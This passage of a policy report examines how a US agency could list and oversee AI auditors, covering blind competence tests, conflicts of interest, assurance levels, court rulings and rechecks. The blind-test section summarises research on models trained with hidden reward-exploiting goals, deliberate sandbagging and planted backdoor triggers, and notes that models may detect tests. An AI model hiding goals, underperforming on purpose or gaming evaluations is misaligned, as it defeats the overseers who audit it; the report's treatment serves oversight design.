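Grants and health payments come closest to the 1952 arrangement, because the government pays for a product that someone else chooses. A school district may spend a federal grant on an AI tutor, and a hospital that gets part of its income from Medicare may buy AI to read scans. Neither can test a model as well as the Pentagon can, so a list of recognised auditors would help them more than it would help a large federal agency.

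If Medicare hospitals could use only audited products, a company that sells diagnostic AI to American hospitals would lose most of its market without an audit. It would depend on federal money nearly as much as a college does. A frontier developer whose general-purpose model is used in the diagnostic tool might still earn very little from hospitals, but the company selling the tool would have a strong reason to ask the developer to get the model audited.

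These gates need firmer legal support. Agencies can add terms to many research grants, but generally need authority from Congress to add conditions to money it has promised the states by formula. CMS can set health and safety rules for hospitals by regulation, but Congress expressly allowed it to rely on private hospital accreditors and would probably have to do the same for AI auditors. Such a law would also have to respect constitutional limits on giving public power to private bodies.

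### Small firms, open models and agencies without tools

The cost of an audit falls hardest on small firms. Suppose a company has $5 million in sales, 10 per cent of them federal, and keeps 20 cents of each dollar as profit. It earns $100,000 a year from federal work and would give up that work rather than pay $200,000 for an audit, even if it expected to pass easily. About 34 per cent of the contracts that Denford and colleagues counted were small-business set-asides, which larger companies may not bid for. GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business only in October (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). PSC (2026), a trade group for federal contractors, has asked GSA for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens.

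A threshold would solve most of this problem. The audit could apply only to developers above a certain size or to models above a certain capability. A small firm that built a product on an audited model could rely on the developer's certificate, and would need its own audit only for high-stakes uses, such as deciding who receives benefits. A threshold based only on revenue would miss the small firms that build risky systems of their own.

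A condition on federal money is harder to apply to open-weight models. Their developers publish the numerical parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. A developer may have no contract with the government and no reason to pay an auditor. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter in July urging the protection of open-weight models, and Nvidia told GSA that the agency's draft clause would shut them out. The final clause relaxes its rules on foreign ownership and control for fully open models, whose developers also publish their code and data, but not for models that are only open-weight.

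An auditor can test published weights without the developer's permission, and a single test could serve every agency that used the same version. The contractor hosting the model could pay for the test, or several contractors could split the cost. But if the developer did not cooperate, the auditor could not examine how it trained the model or protected its systems. Agencies would have to accept a narrower certificate for these models or stop using them. A narrower certificate seems reasonable for low-risk work, especially if the agency runs the model on its own computers.

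An audit requirement could also leave agencies without a tool they need. Many agencies started using AI at nominal prices and now depend on it. If the only suitable model lacked an audit, an official would have to choose between following the rule and doing the agency's work. To avoid the problems of the Pentagon's cybersecurity audits, the government could apply the requirement first to new contracts for high-risk uses and expand it only when auditors could take more clients.

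Agencies would still need waivers for emergencies and for products with no audited alternative. If waivers were easy to get, every developer would expect one, which would make the audit requirement meaningless, and officials could use them to favour one company over another. A senior official should therefore have to sign each waiver and publish the reasons, and it should expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months. If the same product needed a third waiver, Congress could reasonably ask whether the developer was refusing the audit or the government had recognised too few auditors.

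## What should an AI auditor have to show to be listed?

To be listed, an AI auditor should have to prove that its reviewers can tell a bad AI system from a good one, because officials who rely on its certificate will often have no other way of noticing that it missed something. The Department of Education lists accreditors without requiring similar proof that their reviewers can tell a bad college from a good one.

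### The college criteria, adapted

The table compares the main requirements in the Department's regulations, 34 CFR Part 602, with what an AI auditor should show.

| | Subject | College accreditor | AI auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Standards | Has written standards and applies them consistently | The same |
| Keep | Fairness | Gives written findings, a chance to reply and an appeal | The same, with shorter deadlines |
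| Keep | Public members | At least one in seven decision-makers | The same |
| Change | Scope of recognition | Types of college and degree | Kinds of audit, and how deep each one goes |
| Change | Experience | One accredited college or programme, from July 2027 | Completed or trial audits that officials can inspect |
| Change | Staff | Training, and "education or experience" | Results in blind tests |
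| Change | Independence | Separation from related trade associations | Separation from the developer and its competitors |
| Change | Monitoring | Regular reviews and yearly figures | Stated conditions under which each finding expires |
| Change | Public reporting | Decisions on colleges | Findings, their limits, and the auditor's own test record |
| Drop | Letters of support | Letters from colleges, educators and employers | None from developers |
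| Add | Access | No equivalent | Contracts that secure the evidence each kind of audit needs |
| Add | Security | No equivalent | Safe handling of models, trade secrets and test questions |
| Add | New methods | No equivalent | A plan for replacing tests as models change |

The letters should be dropped because a developer's praise is poor evidence that an auditor is strict. Developers should keep the right to reply, since auditors make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would let a developer correct errors at set points in the audit and would put its replies on record, to prevent negotiation over the conclusions.

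Some of the additions exist elsewhere. ISO/IEC 42006 covers what certifiers' staff must know about AI, and the FRONTIER Act would have applicants explain how they will keep their methods current. Neither appears to require an auditor to show that it can find faults.

### Blind tests of competence

In a blind test, a laboratory prepares AI systems with known faults and gives them to the applicant without revealing what the faults are or how many there are. One model might leak passwords whenever a certain phrase appears in a message. Another might refuse dangerous requests in English but answer them in a less common language. The applicant audits the systems as usual, and the laboratory compares the report with its list of the faults. A firm that audits management processes could take a similar test on a mock company's files, which might show that an executive approved a release before the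 safety results arrived.

Some of the systems should have no planted faults. Otherwise an applicant could score full marks by reporting every problem it could think of.

American medical laboratories already take tests like this. Several times a year they receive samples whose contents only the organiser knows, and for most kinds of analysis federal rules require them to get at least 80 per cent right. Researchers have tried the idea on AI, but only on a small scale. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers,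 failed.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) describes a harder exercise with a worse result. One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably tell them from the others. If every applicant failed such a test, the government would at least learn that they lacked this skill before a law came to depend on it.

#### How much a score reveals

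An auditor that finds 16 of 20 planted faults scores 80 per cent, but it may have been lucky or unlucky in which faults it was given. At 95 per cent confidence, its true detection rate could be between about 58 and 92 per cent. The table gives the range for other scores, using the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions.

| Faults found | Score | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
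| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39–78% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74–85% |

An auditor that found 12 faults could therefore be as good as one that found 16. A pass mark of 16 out of 20 would also produce many wrong decisions. An auditor that really detects 80 per cent of faults would fail the test 37 per cent of the time, and one that detects only 70 per cent would pass it 24 per cent of the time.

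These figures are accurate only if each fault is an independent trial. In practice, an auditor that misses one fault in a system may also miss related ones, which would make the true uncertainty larger. A single small test can reject applicants that find almost nothing, but it cannot rank the rest. To do that, the government would need to add up results over several years and publish each auditor's total with its uncertainty range.

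Planted faults also test only for problems that somebody has already thought of. An auditor could become very good at finding hidden passphrases and still miss a danger that nobody had imagined. So officials should also read an applicant's past audits, and sometimes give two applicants the same system to audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If two listed auditors often disagree about the same system, a certificate from either one is less reliable than it seems.

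### Ties to developers and their rivals

A skilled auditor may still keep quiet about what it finds. The criteria for college accreditors do little to address this problem, since they leave accreditors dependent on the colleges they judge.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has written its own independence standard, AEF-1. Its checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who have just left the developer, recently consulted for it or hope to join it. One evaluator on a team that assessed Anthropic before its stock market listing was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the team also worked there. The evaluation's published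 disclosures apparently mentioned the talks, but disclosure does not remove the temptation to favour a prospective employer. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats an author's financial ties as relevant for four years.

A developer's competitors can also have influence over its auditor. AEF-1 bars the developer under examination from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require disclosure of any stake Anthropic still holds. But if Goodfire reported a serious problem at OpenAI, OpenAI could easily use the investment to cast doubt on the report.

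Auditors applying to be listed should have to disclose past work, pending job offers and interests in competitors. Disqualifying everyone with such a tie would exclude too many experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise in which the lead auditor may hold no shares in the developer and must observe a waiting period after working there, while a recent employee may still help with a narrow technical task.

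Limits on income from a single client are harder to apply. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay within 15 per cent, and there may not be seven such developers for all the auditors to share. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

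Auditors can also depend on developers for computing power. METR used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units developers use to bill for model use, to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI paid for the tokens. Listing rules that considered only fees would miss this payment, although it doesn't prove bias.

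### The Gujarat experiment

All these rules leave the developer free to choose its auditor. The best evidence on what happens when somebody else chooses comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, which required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory normally hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator at 473 factories. They left about half under the usual rules and changed several things for the others:

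- Researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians remeasured a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

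Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly only under the new one, so they evidently already knew how to take a correct reading. They would have passed a test of competence. If auditors only had to show skill to be listed, regardless of how they were paid, the list could fill up with capable auditors who say what their clients want.

The experiment made all its changes at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the rechecks or the central pool. A government that copied only the cheapest part might get much less than the full effect.

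### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published in September 2026, calls for a federal body that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would finance the system through fees, some of which would help new auditors enter the market. These developers would no longer pick their auditors, so an auditor that reported bad news would have less reason to fear losing the next job.

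Several features of the Gujarat experiment may not transfer to AI audits. In Gujarat, a technician could return to the same chimney and compare its emissions with a legal limit. Two honest AI auditors may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, so a bonus for accuracy would have to be based mostly on planted faults and tests that a second auditor could repeat.

Factory auditors were also fairly interchangeable, whereas an auditor of a frontier developer may need months to learn how the company works, and only two or three auditors may have the right skills for a given job. The clearinghouse could draw at random from auditors with the right scope and no conflict, but if there were only two, the developer could often guess which one was coming. Developers would also object to showing their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not chosen. They should probably have a right to reject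 an auditor for a stated security reason, but not simply for a reputation for strictness.

The biggest difference is that the law required audits of Gujarat's factories, whereas the proposal's fee system is voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. Requiring an audit for federal money would partly solve this if only audits assigned by the clearinghouse counted.

Politics could also affect assignments. The Federation of American Scientists argues that private auditors should do the testing, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But a federal clearinghouse would face the same political pressure, and an official who wanted to hurt a developer could assign it a hostile auditor. A published lottery would make that much harder than letting staff choose the "best match".

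### Scope and depth

An AI auditor should be recognised for particular subjects, such as cybersecurity, biological weapons or a company's decision-making, and for a particular depth of audit.

The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues are a good starting point for defining the depth of an audit, because they link the confidence an audit can give to the evidence the auditor sees. The cost estimates in the table are also theirs and are very uncertain.

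| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through the developer's interface, and a few internal documents | Almost anything the developer hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, training and test records, and staff in several departments | Faults in systems it did not sample, and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
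| 3 | Several years | Every model in full, and any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, the hardware, and sites at short notice | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought Level 1 was achievable immediately and Level 2 by the middle of the year. They were unsure about Levels 3 and 4, which need technology that is not yet finished. They recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. Their cost estimates may already be out of date, since METR's tokens for a single inquiry cost about as much as they expected an entire Level 1 audit to cost.

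Independence rules become stricter at higher levels. Level 1 requires only ordinary disclosure. Level 2 adds waiting periods for former employees and limits on dependence on one client. At Level 3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. The Level 3 rule is sensible because nobody should rely on an audit designed to catch a developer's deception if that developer is paying for it.

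The same authors propose a tiered accreditation programme for individual auditors. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could then earn endorsements in areas such as biosecurity or testing what models can do. An organisation could be accredited if it had enough certified staff and a sound system for checking its own work, and governments could require this accreditation for procurement. People without certificates could still do limited technical jobs, which would let newcomers learn.

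Few organisations will have every endorsement. An accounting firm could lead the work and hire a specialist to test the model, as long as one of them takes responsibility for the whole audit. Otherwise each may assume that the other checked, for example, how the developer protects the model from theft.

### Access, security and what went unexamined

An applicant should have to show that its standard contract terms would get it the evidence its scope requires. The fourth team's failure in the hidden-goal experiment suggests why this matters, although one failure is slim evidence. For a Level 2 audit, the contract should give the auditor access to records, staff and versions of the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw a negative conclusion if the developer refuses something without a good reason, as financial auditors do when a client withholds its books.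 The government needs access too, because officials can't check an audit whose evidence is all confidential. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, suggests that professional bodies consider standard terms that let them see information about an auditor's clients, and a government list would need similar terms.

Giving auditors access to a frontier model creates a security risk, because a thief who copied it from an auditor's laptop could run it without any safeguards. Auditors can reduce this risk by working at the developer's offices, using monitored computers or limiting the most sensitive material to a few people. The developer also should not see the auditor's test questions, since it could train its next model on them.

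A badly run test can also hurt outsiders. A 2026 testing incident involving Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, gives officials good reason to ask every applicant how it keeps models away from real networks during tests.

Even a well-run audit leaves most of a company unexamined. A developer may have dozens of versions of its models, including internal ones with fewer safeguards than the public product. An auditor can correctly find that the main chatbot is safe while a riskier model runs inside the company. Desai warns that customers might mistake such a finding for a broader endorsement. Every certificate should therefore name the versions the auditor examined, list any important omissions, and give the reason for each, because a buyer should draw very different conclusions if the developer refused access than if the auditor ran out of time.

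An auditor can meet every criterion for listing and describe the scope of its audit honestly, yet still produce a useless report if the law requires it to examine too little or the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which has set out eight factors needed for effective outside assessment, warns that a poorly designed system could miss the most serious sources of risk and protect AI companies more than people. Its example is New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

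### Tests that keep up with the models

A college accreditor can use the same standards for ten years, but a test of an AI model may stop working much sooner. The test may be too easy for new models, its questions may have leaked into training data, or models may detect the test and behave better during it. An applicant should have to explain how it would notice each of these problems and what it would do next.

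A good plan would include a reserve of unpublished questions, and might include marked text, known as "canary" data, that lets an auditor check whether a developer has trained on the test. When the auditor replaces a test, it should run both the old and new versions on the same models for a while, so that readers can tell whether a better score comes from a safer model or an easier test. It should also write down its questions and pass marks before it sees any results. Otherwise it could change a pass mark after learning that its client had just missed it.

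Findings also need an expiry rule, because a model can become riskier if its developer gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each certificate state the conditions it rests on and lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes. They would reassess management practices once or twice a year, review each major release as it happens, and monitor the model's day-to-day behaviour automatically. There is no agreement yet on how big a change should cancel a certificate. Until then, each applicant should publish and explain its own rule.

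The public needs to see the results. A full report may contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack, so the complete version could go to the developer's board and, where the law provides, a regulator. Everyone else could get a summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The auditor should also publish its own record, including how many audits it started and finished, how many clients failed and how it did in blind tests, so that buyers can question an auditor that has passed every client.

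### Is the science too young?

CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls assessing AI systems an open technical problem and describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. People also disagree about which risks matter most. If a government wrote today's tests into its criteria, auditors might keep running them long after they stopped being informative, and developers would learn to pass them.

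This is a good argument against official lists of approved tests, but a much weaker one against requiring auditors to take blind tests, disclose conflicts or report what an audit left out, because none of these requirements depends on a particular method. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended in 2024 that auditors without agreed standards should "show their work" so that others could evaluate them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* does favour a set of approved methods, but one that can change with the technology.

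The objection is right for some subjects, though. If no auditor can reliably detect a model that underperforms on purpose, the government should not recognise anyone for that work. It could still recognise auditors for ordinary security tests, where the methods are older and the results are easier to check. A list with gaps would be awkward if the law required an audit of everything, but Congress could see from it which requirements it could not yet enforce.

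### Would only incumbents qualify?

To meet strict criteria, a new auditor would have to pay for secure computers, expensive specialists and a great deal of model use before it earned anything. Large accounting firms and evaluators with rich donors can afford this. The list could then protect incumbents, as the SEC's list of credit rating agencies did.

The SEC's entry test did harm partly because it rewarded reputation. In a blind test, an unknown group of university researchers could outscore a famous firm by performing better. A requirement for a "demonstrated track record", which Tech Policy Press suggests for assessors, would work against such a group unless trial audits counted towards it. Public money or developers' pooled fees could also cover the cost of the test. If each applicant had to pay $400,000 for tokens, selection would depend mostly on who could afford to take the test.

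Listing auditors for narrow scopes would help too. A five-person firm could qualify for biological risks alone and work under a larger lead auditor, without having to learn to inspect a company's accounts. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academics, who have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income.

These measures would probably produce plenty of auditors for ordinary products and management systems. But only a handful of organisations are likely to qualify at first for the deepest audits of frontier developers, and perhaps none at Levels 3 and 4. The government should leave those parts of the list empty until somebody qualifies, and make federal money conditional only on audits that listed auditors can perform.

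## How should the recognition process change for AI?

A process for recognising AI auditors would have to reach decisions faster than the Department of Education does, grant recognition for shorter terms and regularly repeat some of the auditors' work. It would also need officials who understand AI and can turn down an auditor, or keep one, without fear of the White House. No federal office clearly has both that expertise and that independence, and a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 made the independence harder to protect.

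### Who should decide?

| Body | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Education | Decades of hearings and appeals over evaluators | No expertise in AI |
| CAISSI | Staff who test advanced models | Small budget, no permanent director, close to the White House |
| New office in the Commerce Department | Powers written for the job | Starts without staff or experience |
| Private board under a federal agency | Could pay and hire more like a company | Needs an official to approve its decisions |

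The Department of Education's procedure, with its public petitions, written findings and appeals, is worth copying. But the department's staff know colleges and could not judge whether an applicant's test for a hidden fault in an AI model works.

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has more relevant skills. But its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute now fills in. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

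That November story, by the Associated Press, relies on two unnamed former officials for its account of CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they are consistent with each other.

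Some people think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. That might be worth the risk for a centre that only tests models, but the risk is much greater for a body that chooses who may audit OpenAI or Anthropic, because the White House negotiates voluntary pledges with those companies and the administration is fighting one of them in court.

CAISSI is also too small. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries. Public bodies did more of the auditing where information was sensitive, compliance was costly to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, for example, public bodies take part in every stage of an audit. In radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

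Advanced AI looks more like aviation on most of these points. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the deepest tests of models and leave governance and security audits to private firms under public oversight. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. CAISSI's whole budget would pay for 40 at $250,000 per person. The study describes who audits in each industry but did not measure which arrangement works best, so it is only a guide to common practice.

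The FRONTIER Act, the licensing bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Secretary of Commerce appoint the new Under Secretary who licenses IVOs, without requiring a Senate vote. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks could advise on granting and revoking licences.

A new office with clear duties seems the best of the four choices, provided it can borrow CAISSI's testers while it recruits its own. Congress should make the head of the office subject to Senate confirmation. Congress could also appoint some of the panel's members, as it does for the committee that advises the Secretary of Education about accreditors.

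### What the Supreme Court changed

When Congress wanted to shield an agency from the president, it used to put several commissioners in charge and let the president dismiss them only for a cause such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices ruled that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. They held that the president must be free to dismiss officials who exercise executive power.

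The ruling changes little for the heads of the Education and Commerce departments, whom presidents could already dismiss. Its main effect here is to rule out an independent commission for AI auditors as an alternative. Such a commission would write rules, decide applications and strike off auditors, and courts would probably treat all of these as executive powers. On the same day, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal, but it relied on the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI commission would not share.

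The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that Congress can still require Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members present, or more than a simple majority for a decision. Each option has drawbacks. If four of a board's five members had to agree to remove an auditor, two members could protect a bad one. It would be better to require the extra votes only when members want to overrule their expert staff. The president could also still dismiss members from the other party, as Trump did at the FTC. If the board could not act without those members, dismissing them would prevent it from purging auditors but also from adding new ones to the list.

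The Court left open whether the president may directly dismiss lower-ranking officials, and the ruling may also affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants. If those protections end too, staff who recommend listing an unpopular auditor could be fired for it.

Procedural rules may therefore be the most useful safeguard left. Congress can require the office to publish the staff's recommendation, the evidence and the reasons for each decision. An auditor could then ask a court to overturn a decision that ignored the evidence.

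That court would also decide for itself what the law means. Judges once had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Suppose a law said only that auditors must be "independent", and the office rejected a firm that got a fifth of its income from one developer. A judge could disagree and find that the firm was independent.

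Careful drafting would avoid most of this problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that courts still respect discretion that Congress has given an agency, as long as the agency stays within its limits and reasons properly. The 1952 GI Bill required the Commissioner to list accreditors that "he determines to be reliable authority", which seems to leave the judgment to the Commissioner. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require the Under Secretary to write the rules on conflicts of interest.

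*Slaughter* is the more serious ruling for auditor recognition because it gives the president more control over the office. *Loper Bright* gives judges more power, which a judge could use to stop officials from twisting the criteria against an auditor they disliked.

### Could a private board do it?

Congress could let a private board recognise auditors under an agency's supervision. The Federation of American Scientists points out that an independent board with government oversight already accredits the auditors of public companies.

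The Constitution limits such a board's power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that the government may use private help only if an agency has authority over the private body and supervises its work. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours that would bind their smaller competitors. In 1940 it upheld a revised law, under which boards of producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In a 2025 case about telephone subsidies, the Court said that an agency's approval is enough even if the agency gives it freely.

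Appeals courts disagree about whether the Constitution allows private bodies to act first and face government review later. A private authority polices doping and safety in horse racing, and its penalties take effect before the FTC reviews them unless an official grants a delay. The Fifth Circuit found the authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional, while the Sixth Circuit rejected a similar challenge. By September 2026, parties in both cases had asked the Supreme Court to step in.

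In the safest design, the board would investigate and recommend, and a federal official would decide before anything takes effect. An official who approved every recommendation might satisfy the courts but would add no protection against a lax board.

A private board would also be less independent than it sounds. If Congress created it and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors, courts might treat it as part of the government, as they have treated the passenger railway Amtrak. The president could then claim the power to dismiss its directors. If the board stayed private, an official whom the president can dismiss would still make the final decisions.

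#### Would the auditors hold government power?

A developer that failed its audit might argue that the auditor was exercising government power. The closest precedent is the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida v. Secretary, US Department of Education* (2026). The court rejected Florida's argument that Congress had handed accreditors the government's power to decide which colleges qualify for aid. It reasoned that accreditors were judging colleges long before the Higher Education Act, and that the Department still makes the funding decision. An agency may also rely on a private decision that has a reasonable connection to its own.

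AI auditors would be harder to defend than college accreditors, because a newly created class of licensed auditor would lack the accreditors' century of private practice. *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*, a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, questions whether that history answers Florida's objection even for colleges, since the state was complaining about what happens once federal money depends on accreditation.

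Florida also had to give up its due process argument, because states have no constitutional right to due process. Companies do, and the decision in the 1936 coal case rested on the danger of letting businesses govern their rivals. A developer could make the same complaint about an auditor partly owned by a competitor. Rules against such ties would therefore improve the audits and help the scheme survive in court. The scheme would also be easier to defend if the agency buying the AI read the audit and made its own decision about eligibility.

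### Letting new auditors in

Requiring experience could exclude every auditor at the start. If auditors needed two years of recognised audits to join the list, and developers hired only listed auditors, nobody could complete the two years. The Department of Education's two-year rule created much the same problem for new college accreditors.

The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this mistake because its conditions for an IVO licence do not include past audits. But for the separate yearly compliance audit, an auditor would need experience in employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models, so a new firm might not qualify even if such experts founded it.

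Provisional recognition would solve the problem. An applicant that passed blind tests and checks on its security and conflicts of interest could take on, say, two clients. Its certificates would have to count for federal purposes, or few developers would hire it. In return, a government team would accompany the auditor on its first audit and repeat part of its second before any agency relied on either audit for high-risk uses. Provisional status would end after 18 months unless the office had granted full recognition. Without a fixed end, officials could put off refusing a weak auditor indefinitely.

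Every auditor would be provisional when the list opened, so the office should admit only as many as its staff can accompany. It should also have a deadline for deciding on applications. Medicare must decide on a hospital accreditor within 210 days. An AI office could aim for 120, because blind tests would supply much of the evidence. A deadline would make it harder for officials to block an auditor by leaving its application unanswered.

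### How long should recognition last?

The Department of Education's five-year maximum would be too long for AI. An AI auditor granted five years' recognition in December 2021 would have qualified almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its recognition would last until December 2026. Two years would be more sensible. To limit paperwork, a renewal could consist of new blind tests and a review of what had changed.

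Some events should trigger an earlier review, such as the auditor losing key staff, a developer buying a stake in it, or a test no longer working because models have learned to recognise it. The FRONTIER Act would require revoking the whole licence for obsolete methods, which is too drastic when only one method has failed. An outdated test of hacking skills doesn't show that the auditor's work on biological weapons is unsound. The office could instead suspend recognition for hacking tests alone and give the auditor 60 days to find a replacement.

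When a developer changes its model, the certificate needs to be reviewed, but the auditor's recognition usually doesn't. The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification". Its examples include releasing a model's weights or adding a feature, if the change requires a new risk assessment. A funding condition could use the same criteria to decide when a developer needs a new audit.

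### Rechecking finished audits

In a repeat audit, modelled on Medicare's old repeat inspections, a government team would examine the same version of the model without seeing the first auditor's conclusions, then compare its findings with the auditor's. Developers would need to keep the audited version available for several months. The FRONTIER Act would require developers and IVOs to keep full reports and supporting material for at least five years, so that a team could retrace an audit from its records.

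The bill would probably cover about six very large developers at first. If each received two reports a year, the minimum, the office would have 12 reports to choose from. The chance of finding at least one defective audit is

*1 − (1 − d)ⁿ*

where *d* is the share of audits that are defective and *n* is the number rechecked. If one audit in five is defective, rechecking three gives a chance of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Rechecking all 12 gives about 93 per cent. The table adds two less favourable cases.

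| Audits rechecked | One in five defective, perfect rechecks | One in five defective, rechecks catch 70% of defects | One in twenty defective, perfect rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% | 5% |
| 3 | 49% | 36% | 14% |
| 6 | 74% | 60% | 26% |
| 12 | 93% | 84% | 46% |

These figures assume that each audit has an independent chance of being defective. But an auditor that uses a faulty test for one client will probably use it for the others, so its defective audits would come in clusters, and a few rechecks could miss them all.

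Even a few rechecks would put pressure on auditors. If the office picked three of the 12 reports at random, an auditor responsible for four of them would have about a 75 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked. The selection must be random for this to work, although the office could add rechecks where it suspects a problem.

Repeating whole audits would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a Level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, so repeating three would use nearly a third of CAISSI's budget, and repeating 12 would exceed it. The team could save money by repeating only the tests that matter most, and fees from developers could cover the remaining cost.

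#### Too few audits to rank auditors

The office would have too few recheck results to rank auditors. Suppose three auditors share the six developers, each auditor writes four reports a year, and the office rechecks every report perfectly. Suppose also that a good auditor gets 10 per cent of its reports wrong and a poor one 30 per cent. After a year, there is a 40 per cent chance that the poor auditor's record is at least as good as the good one's.

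The office would need about 62 reports from each auditor to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Collecting them at four a year would take more than 15 years, and by then the models and the auditors' staff would have changed. Real disasters would be an even worse basis for ranking auditors, since they should be much rarer than defective reports. The office should use a failed recheck to find out what went wrong in that audit, and compare auditors by their results in blind tests, which a laboratory can run in much larger numbers.

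### Penalties, appeals and removal

If an office's only penalty is removing an auditor from the list, it will hesitate to use it, just as college accreditors hesitated to withdraw accreditation. For a first careless mistake, the office could publish a correction and make the auditor redo the work at its own expense. For further mistakes, it could recheck the auditor's work more often, ban it from taking new clients or withdraw its recognition for one subject. The office would reserve removal for auditors that deceive officials, leak a developer's models or keep failing.

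The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence after certain findings. An official who only wanted an auditor to improve would then have a reason not to make the finding. But the bill also calls for rules on when an auditor must take corrective action or lose its licence, and the Under Secretary might be able to include lesser penalties in those rules.

An auditor should be able to appeal to an official who took no part in the first decision and must rule within, say, 60 days. Both sides would need a fixed deadline for submitting evidence, and the official would have to consider everything submitted by then. Otherwise a removed auditor could win in court on procedure, as ACICS did. During the appeal, the auditor could finish its current audits but not take on new clients. A suspension for suspected fraud or a security leak should start immediately. If a private board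 ran the system, a federal official should approve even urgent suspensions before they take effect, given the dispute over horse racing.

#### Certificates and contracts after removal

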